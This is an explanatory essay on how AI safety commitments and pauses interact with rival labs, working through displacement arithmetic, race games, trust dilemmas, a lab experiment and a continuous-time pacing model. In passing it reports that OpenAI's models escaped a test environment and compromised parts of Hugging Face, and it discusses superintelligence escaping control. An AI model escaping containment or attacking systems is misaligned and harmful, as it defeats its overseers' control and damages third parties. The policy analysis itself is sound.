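# How AI safety commitments treat rivals, and how rivals respond to restraint

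## What it means to assume that a rival stays still

AI safety commitments are promises, company policies and laws that limit work on artificial intelligence when it becomes dangerous. A company may promise to stop training a model that passes a set threshold for danger, campaigners may call on every developer to pause, and a legislature may impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Such commitments rarely bind everyone who could do the same work, so how much safety they provide depends partly on what those who aren't bound do next.

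OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a choice of this kind in the summer of 2026. In July its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7 OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might be capable of cyberattacks at the "critical" level defined in its own policy. It then announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Four days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its rival Anthropic had said that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

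Anyone weighing that halt had to guess at Anthropic's next move, and the simplest guess is that Anthropic would do whatever it had already planned. This guess makes the fixed-rival assumption, which is that competitors and adversaries would behave the same whether or not anyone made the commitment being judged. A fixed rival may be training its next model as fast as its chips allow, but its plan doesn't change in response to the commitment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned from a fixed rival in September 2026 when he said that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On this assumption, China would pull ahead by keeping its current pace while America paused.

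The assumption can also make restraint seem more beneficial than it is. A company that halts a project and counts all of the avoided danger as a gain has assumed that nobody else will take up the project.

A reaction is the change in a rival's behaviour that a commitment causes, so it excludes anything the rival would have done anyway. Anthropic's refusal to pause, for example, was reported alongside OpenAI's pause but came first, so it cannot have been a reaction. Reactions are hard to measure because nobody can observe what the rival would have done without the commitment, so it has to be estimated.

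### Four answers to restraint

A rival may ignore the restraint because it does not believe the restraint is real, because the restraint is too short to matter, or because its best move is the same either way.

When a laboratory stops, a rival may speed up. The laboratory leaves customers unserved and may lose staff and investors, and the rival can use all of them. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes the related argument that government pauses would push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

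A rival may respond to restraint by copying it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines Anthropic stopping for three months, moving all its resources to safety work and letting outsiders check. Its author expects enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, since the heads of both have said roughly that they would stop if the others did. A commenter thinks a cascade is very unlikely, and adds that a company can try this only once. The case for copying relies heavily on what executives have said, which they could say without giving anything up, though the author also points to the stir among governments when Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos.

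A rival may also attack the restraint politically. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the option of a coordinated slowdown, David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, answered that the company wanted "the government to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the proposal a rhetorical play ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Neither man spoke for a competing laboratory, but a rival can make the same charge. If people believe it, other companies have less reason to follow and lawmakers less reason to listen.

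### When stopping makes things worse

A fixed-rival estimate assumes that when one lab stops, its rival continues at the same pace, so it leaves out the danger that the rival speeds up. Suppose that Lab A's work on the most capable models carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and that the same work at Lab B, a less careful rival, carries 3%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. If A stops and B continues at the same pace, total risk falls by 1 percentage point.

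B may, however, take over part of the activity that A gave up. Displacement, written *d*, is the share of the activity one actor gives up that others take over. A's halt removes 1 point of risk and B's extra work adds 3*d*, so the change in risk is −1 + 3*d* points. This is zero when *d* is one third. If *d* is higher, the halt raises risk overall, even though A has stopped completely, as promised. If B slows down in response, *d* is negative and risk falls by more than it would if B stayed still.

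| What B does after A stops | *d* | Change in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drops work equal to a fifth of A's | −0.2 | −1.6 points |
| Stands still | 0 | −1 point |
| Takes over a fifth of A's work | 0.2 | −0.4 points |
| Takes over a third | 0.33 | none |
| Takes over half | 0.5 | +0.5 points |
| Takes over all of it | 1 | +2 points |

The break-even share is A's risk divided by B's. If the two labs are equally careful, A's halt cannot backfire until B has taken over all of A's work. If B is ten times as dangerous, a tenth is enough. An argument against stopping therefore needs estimates of how much work will move and how much more dangerous the rival is, and a lab can easily deceive itself about the second. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each lab might believe itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.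 If A and B each put the other's risk at three times its own, both will calculate a break-even share of one third, and at least one of them will be wrong about the other's relative risk.

The formula leaves out time, which also matters because work takes a while to move. The LessWrong post on a three-month pause relies on this delay when it argues that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could not catch up significantly in that time.

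### Substitutes and complements

The sign of *d* depends on how A's halt changes B's incentives. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced the terms economists use for the two cases. Restraint by two labs is a strategic substitute when A's slowing makes speeding up more attractive to B, perhaps because a little extra effort would win B the market with A out of the way. Restraint is a strategic complement when A's slowing makes slowing more attractive to B, since B was hurrying only because A was.

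Modellers disagree about which of the two describes AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago News' summary of the results, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, describes complements, in that a company's competitors should also slow if it can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. This effect depends on the commitment being convincing, and the paper's abstract claims only that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

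In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that when one lab slows down, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. In his model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. When one lab slows a little, every rival's chance of winning goes up. With three or more evenly matched labs, a month's head start then shifts a rival's odds by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful. For *N* evenly matched labs, Gan shows that the second effect is stronger and rivals slow down too when the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value a surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. The prize must be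 more than three times that value for three labs and more than eight times for four, while for two labs a prize of any size is enough. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when there are more competitors.

Gan also models a large act of restraint. Three labs start out using half their computing power for capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from a published scenario rather than estimating himself. One lab then cuts its share almost to nothing. The other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If they had stayed at 50%, Gan's formula for industry-wide hazard would give about 61%. In this model, assuming that rivals stay still misses their reaction but overstates the risk by only about four points. A rule binding all three labs to the same low share brings the risk down to 6%. Most of the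 gap between 57% and 6% exists because the rivals keep racing, a little slower than before.

People who argue about AI races more often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This also assumes a fixed rival, since a rival with those payoffs has no reason to answer restraint with restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another LessWrong post, calculates when the race becomes a different game. The post assumes that the first superintelligent system settles everything, and sets the value of a mutual pause at zero. Building while the other side pauses is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning times the value of winning exceeds the chance of doom times its harm. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good,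 building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom passes 10%. Above that level the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will, and prefers to race if it is not.

The companies' position may be closer to a stag hunt than the label "prisoner's dilemma" suggests. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, that assurance would not help, because a player who knew the other was going to slow down would still gain by racing.

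### Promises with and without conditions

A unilateral commitment binds one actor whatever the others do. OpenAI's August pause was one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*).

What a conditional commitment requires depends on what rivals do. Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. In the passage that Felstead quotes, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier (the most capable AI systems at the time, and the companies that build them) verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued there that a pause by one company would change who leads and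 achieve little else.

Making a halt conditional on a rival slowing down changes the rival's incentives. A unilateral halt gives the rival what it wants right away and lets it decide later whether to exploit it, whereas under a conditional halt it has to slow down to get anything. Even a rival that would have sped up against a lone pauser might accept that exchange. However, the condition creates a legal risk. Felstead explains that a company pausing alone runs little risk under American antitrust law, which targets agreements, while competitors who formally agree to pause may be restricting output together, which courts ordinarily condemn without considering their reasons.

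Public argument often confuses a mutual pause with a unilateral one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter repeatedly proposes a mutual, enforceable pause with China, and an opponent replies each time that a unilateral pause would be suicidal. The supporter's position resembles that of the activist group PauseAI, which asks for an international treaty and says that China must sign it.

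It also matters who the rival is. Competitors are other developers who want the same customers. A catastrophe would hurt them too, so they have at least some reason to match restraint. Adversaries are hostile states and people who misuse models. Martin mentions an Anthropic report on users who tried to get its model Claude to help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Such a person will not become more careful because Anthropic has. He will look for another model, so the effect of Anthropic's restraint depends on whether he finds one as good. In American arguments, China is both a competitor and an adversary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down unilaterally would cede the frontier to China, a worry about both Chinese companies and the Chinese state.

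### Three instruments and two questions

Three kinds of commitment recur in AI policy. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines the "critical" level that Astra may have reached. Anthropic's framework once included a promise to pause, which the company has since withdrawn.

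Pause proposals ask developers or governments to stop training more capable models for a time or until some condition holds. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic technology, published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop certain training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

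A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or a hardware specification, above which legal duties or restrictions apply. It binds rivals in the same jurisdiction equally, but does not cover developers abroad or anyone who can stay just below it.

A reader can ask whether the people who wrote any of these commitments specified what happens if a rival does not follow, and how anyone would know.

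OpenAI's August announcement does not answer the question about rivals. The largest run is on hold pending evidence about OpenAI's own models and safeguards, regardless of what Anthropic does. For part of the pause this is a minor fault, because stopping to repair a leaking test environment removes a danger that does not pass to competitors. A more serious problem for OpenAI is how outsiders could verify the reason for the pause. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) relayed complaints from online commenters that the safety work was close to a black box and that outsiders could hardly tell a pause for safety from a training run that had gone badly.

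Anthropic's June offer accounts for rivals better, since Anthropic would slow down only if they did. But it has only a plan for how Anthropic would know whether they had. The offer depends on verification systems that let one party check that another is keeping its side, and Anthropic presents these as something it will help to build. According to the longer quotation in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, the systems would also have to stop a bad actor from using a coordinated slowdown to jump ahead in secret. How fast they work matters as much as whether they exist. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that the longer a rival takes to respond, the larger the lead a firm can build by breaking a slowdown, and the more tempting it is to break one.

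## Race models with a single choice, and a test of race behaviour with people

In many formal models of an AI race, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so neither can respond to what the other does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early and influential model of this kind.

### A race to cut corners

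In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

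A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the runner-up, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.3, and the runner-up could beat that with any safety level below 0.2. The runner-up's project would then succeed less than a fifth of the time, but it would take the chance because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead. The runner-up would then need a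 safety level below zero to overtake, so the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.6 and still win. The runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5). The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

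When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the chance of disaster in those wins rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set to 1.

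| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, but they lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The risk is lowest in every row when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They suggest that teams might keep their capabilities secret in some circumstances, but add that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

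The leader in the worked example cuts its precautions because of what the runner-up might do. The model therefore captures anticipation but not reaction, since each team chooses only once. Armstrong and colleagues do mention teams gradually lowering their safety in response to each other, but only to explain how they might reach the equilibrium.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader promises total safety, which lowers its score to −0.2. In the equilibrium, the runner-up takes no precautions. If it still took none after the promise, it would win and disaster would be certain. But a runner-up that heard the promise before choosing could win with a safety level of just under 0.7, and would prefer to, because its own project would be more likely to succeed. The chance of disaster would then be about 30%, less than half of what it was before the promise. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out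 this case, but it follows from their rules. The leader would still have no reason to make the promise, because it would lose a race it expected to win.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Much of the later dispute is about what happens if a disaster is worse. The race may then be a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

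In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use one set of payoffs that can produce either game. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country receives *A* and the second *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has only a chance *x* of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

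Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by a quarter, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so a solo sprint gains 2 on average. If the danger costs 1, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma (the row country's payoff comes first):

| Danger costs 1 | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
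| Restrain | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Race | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Racing pays more in both columns, so both countries race and get 5 each when they could have had 6. If the danger costs 4, the same formulas produce a trust dilemma:

| Danger costs 4 | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a country that restrains now yields 4, less than the 6 from restraining too. The belief that the danger outweighs the gain from racing alone turns one game into the other. Racing is still the best response to a country that races, because in this model one racing country already creates the full danger, so a second adds none.

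The payoffs also determine how much each country must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. The chance that the rival restrains itself must be higher than the gain from a solo sprint divided by the loss from the danger. With a gain of 2, this threshold is 50% if the loss is 4, and 10% if the loss is 20. If the loss is 1, the threshold is 200%, so no assurance about the rival could be enough.

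Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing is very dangerous on the racers' own assumptions. People who want America to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, believe that it would bring a decisive military advantage. If they are right, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overpower American democracy. Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0, though their printed table swaps these two numbers, which doesn't fit their argument. With these payoffs, a country should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude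 that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, but the one-in-nine threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 10, which is only an example.

They also describe how a state might decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. An American government might see a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. The 20% is an estimate of what China would do after American restraint, so the decision depends on how the government expects China to react. If a verified agreement brought that figure below 10%, the government would hold back.

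*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* discusses two opponents of this view. One is Hunter Ash, a commentator who rejects most AI safety arguments. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, while on the safety advocates' view building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that has held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with, and Ash thinks racing makes sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In the post's model, however, the threshold is as high as 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because losing matters when deciding how to respond to a rival who races, while the two games differ in how to respond to a rival who pauses.

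The other opponent, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expects any agreement to be extremely unstable, because a few months' lead could become permanent. The post does not refute this objection, because a stag hunt also ends in a race if neither side can tell in time whether the other has stopped cooperating.

Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race becomes widely accepted. In a trust dilemma, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race, which gives the rival a good reason to race too.

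### When a pause is the best answer to a racer

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses carries none. The danger therefore depends on who wins, so a second racer adds to it.

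Four quantities determine which choice is better. The capability gap is the distance between the leader and the laggard. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win, and both states bear it. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less the result depends on who is ahead and who is racing. At σ = 0.1, racing against a state that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by about 4.5.

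For evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 times, each does best to pause even if the other races. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Keeping *W* at 1 and raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

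A wide capability gap can produce what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. With the gap at 0.2, *C* at 2, and *W* and σ back at their first values, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the fixed-rival assumption is correct. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to under 6%, because only a win by the laggard is now dangerous. The leader does better by pausing, even though it knows its rival will race.

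The model understates what states would give up under a moratorium. When both states pause in the model, one of them still gets superintelligence, in perfect safety, so neither has to accept a world without it. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Those are signs of concern, but we can't tell from them how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a victory. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

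These states choose only once, but Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In one version, each country restrains itself until the other races, then races in every later round. Suppose that AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any round, and that progress along the way brings the same benefit at either speed. With the payoffs used earlier, restraint is then stable if the harm from the danger exceeds 0.2, compared with 2 in the single-choice game. A country that starts racing has only one round to benefit before its rival joins in, so expecting this reaction can sustain restraint even where a single choice would lead to a race.

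### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which each participant played a company racing against an anonymous competitor, and the two could respond to each other. The researchers recruited 471 people through the research recruitment website Prolific. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

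In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player whose company had moved furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received half of that each.

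A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, and how often people in each group chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

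| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

In the 10% group, Unsafe was the better choice whatever the other player did. The 60% and 90% groups faced a trust dilemma, at least if players stuck to one choice throughout. Two Safe players earned far more than two Unsafe ones, and neither Safe player would have gained by switching to Unsafe for the whole game. People still chose Unsafe more than half of the time. However, the design allowed a player who chose Unsafe once and Safe from then on to beat an always-Safe opponent by half a step, at small risk.

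Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was close to zero (−0.03 standard deviations). The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. But they ran the groups at different times, and the groups differed in make-up, with South Africans accounting for 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant.

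The findings about reaction come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that people tended to follow their opponent. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the odds ratio was only 1.3, narrowly short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). If people do follow each other in this way, restraint by one player makes the other more restrained, and displacement is negative.

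The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. After two Safe choices, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is barely significant, and only in the regression that also controls for the player's first move. A simpler regression, in which the effect of position does not depend on the previous moves, gives a slight effect in the opposite direction.

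Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who imitate whoever earns more. Each player used one of four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one opening with Safe and one with Unsafe. Always Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is below about 20%. The copier that opens with Unsafe does best between about 20% and 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe does best above that. The simulation fits the experiment best when players often switch strategy at random, so it shows only that copying could have produced the observed pattern.

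The simulation also gives players a reason for restraint when the risk of a setback is high. A player who opens with Safe and then copies an Unsafe opponent stays half a step behind, never wins, and so never faces a setback. When the risk is 90%, losing on purpose is the better strategy. A company could not protect itself from an AI catastrophe this way, because a catastrophe would also harm the losers of the race.

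### What carries over to companies

Games like these are most useful for checking arguments. Someone who says that a company must race because its rivals will is relying on particular beliefs about how bad a disaster would be, how much a head start would help and how likely rivals are to hold back. The models show how those beliefs combine and that racing is not best in every case, but the values have to come from elsewhere. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, and Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk in the moratorium model after reading surveys of AI researchers.

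In these models, the effect of openness also depends on what rivals learn about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, while a trust dilemma can end well only if each side has some assurance about the other's conduct. A company that publishes its test scores shows rivals how close they are, whereas an inspector who confirms that it has stopped a training run shows them that it is keeping its word. But an inspection may reveal both capability and conduct. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and expect it to be manageable for superintelligence projects because these would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

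The experiment's players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and they could not talk, sign contracts or complain to a regulator. A setback hurt only the player who had it. Companies also answer to staff, investors and governments, which may want different things. The result is a reason to look for copying among AI developers, but it is not a measure of how strong that copying would be.

The single-choice models also leave out the timing of real decisions. Anthropic could watch OpenAI's August pause and respond before it ended. Representing that requires a model like Fudenberg and Koh's, in which two firms observe each other and can change speed at any moment.

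## A model of two firms that watch each other and can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace the frontier without a contract or a regulator. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it altogether, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do this in an essay published the same month.

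### A safety threshold that moves

Each firm has a capability, *A*₁ or *A*₂, and at every moment picks a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (full speed). With time measured in years, a firm at full speed adds one unit of capability a year. The safety threshold, *X*, is the highest capability AI can have without any risk of disaster. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If *g* is 0.5, a year of safety work makes another half unit of capability safe, so each year the capability of a firm at full speed rises by half a unit more than the threshold.

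The danger depends on how far the leader (the more capable firm) is above the threshold, a distance *D* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) − *X*. There is no danger at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at the rate λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*), where λ₀ is a risk that appears as soon as the leader crosses the threshold and φ(*D*) is a further risk that starts at zero and may grow with *D*. A rate of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of disaster per year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only the leader's capability counts, so a firm that is behind cannot reduce the danger by slowing down.

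Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *j* is its rival. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. If α is 0.06 and β is 0.04, a unit of progress raises a firm's profit by about 6% and cuts its rival's by about 4%. When both advance by one unit, both profits rise by about 2%. The firms discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*.

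### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria, which are Nash equilibria that meet two further conditions. "Markov" means that a firm's speed depends only on the present state (the two capabilities and the threshold), so a firm cannot punish a rival merely for having cheated in the past. "Perfect" means that each strategy is the best reply from every possible state, even one the firms would never reach. This excludes threats that a firm would not want to carry out.

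In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed forever. Neither responds to anything, so it is correct to assume that each firm's rival is fixed.

The pacing profile depends on which firm is ahead. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move with it at speed *g*. If they are level but above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile, they race. A firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader chooses when to let the follower catch up. It may first race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stop and wait. If the threshold reaches the leader before the follower does, the leader moves with it at speed *g* until the follower draws level. If no such wait is worthwhile, the leader races forever.

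In the pacing profile, the leader stops while the follower carries on at full speed, just before both slow down. Someone watching during the leader's pause might wrongly conclude that restraint had failed. The follower was already racing and did not speed up in response to the pause. Its sprint also helps the leader, because a slower follower would make the leader wait longer and so be less willing to pause.

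### Three levels of risk

Suppose that *r* is 0.05, α − β is 0.02 and *g* is 0.5, and that the hazard is a constant λ at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both pace, their profits grow by 1% a year without risk, and each firm's discounted total is 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25. If both race, profits grow by 2% a year until a disaster ends them, and the total is 1/(0.03 + λ). The totals are equal when λ is 0.01, so if the risk exceeds 1% a year, both firms do better if both pace.

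That is a comparison of two joint outcomes, and neither firm can choose a joint outcome by itself. It does not tell us when racing stops being an equilibrium, which depends on what a firm gains by slowing while its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and in no Markov perfect equilibrium do firms that start level on the threshold pace forever.
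- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α at 0.06 and β at 0.04, the cutoffs are 1% and 3%. The 1% cutoff matches the joint comparison, because a firm that abandons pacing can always earn at least as much as it would if both raced. Between 1% and 3%, the firms may race even though both would earn more by pacing. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

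The next table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, shows the choice facing a leader that is on the threshold and one unit ahead. If the leader slows to speed *g*, a racing follower takes two years to catch up. The values are in years of the leader's current profit.

| What the leader does, and what follows | Risk 0.5% a year | Risk 2% a year | Risk 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races, and the rival races | 28.6 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
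| Slows until caught, then both race | 27.2 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Slows until caught, then both pace | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

When racing carries a 0.5% annual risk of disaster, the leader prefers to race even if slowing would lead to permanent cooperation. Racing at that risk brings a nearly 10% chance of disaster within 20 years and eventually makes it certain, but the firms consider only their own profits, not losses to others, and discount later years heavily.

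At 4%, the leader gains by slowing even against a rival that will never slow down, because two years without danger are worth more to it than its lead. A firm can benefit from slowing alone only if it is ahead. If the two firms are level and only one slows, the other advances the frontier at the same speed as before, so the firm that slowed faces the same danger with less profit.

### When expectations decide

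At 2%, the leader should slow if it expects its rival to pace after catching up, and race if it expects its rival to keep racing. The firms, their profits and the risks are the same in both cases. As in a trust dilemma, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, which gives the rival reason to race. A firm that makes the fixed-rival assumption can therefore be right that its rival is racing, even though the assumption is part of the reason the rival races.

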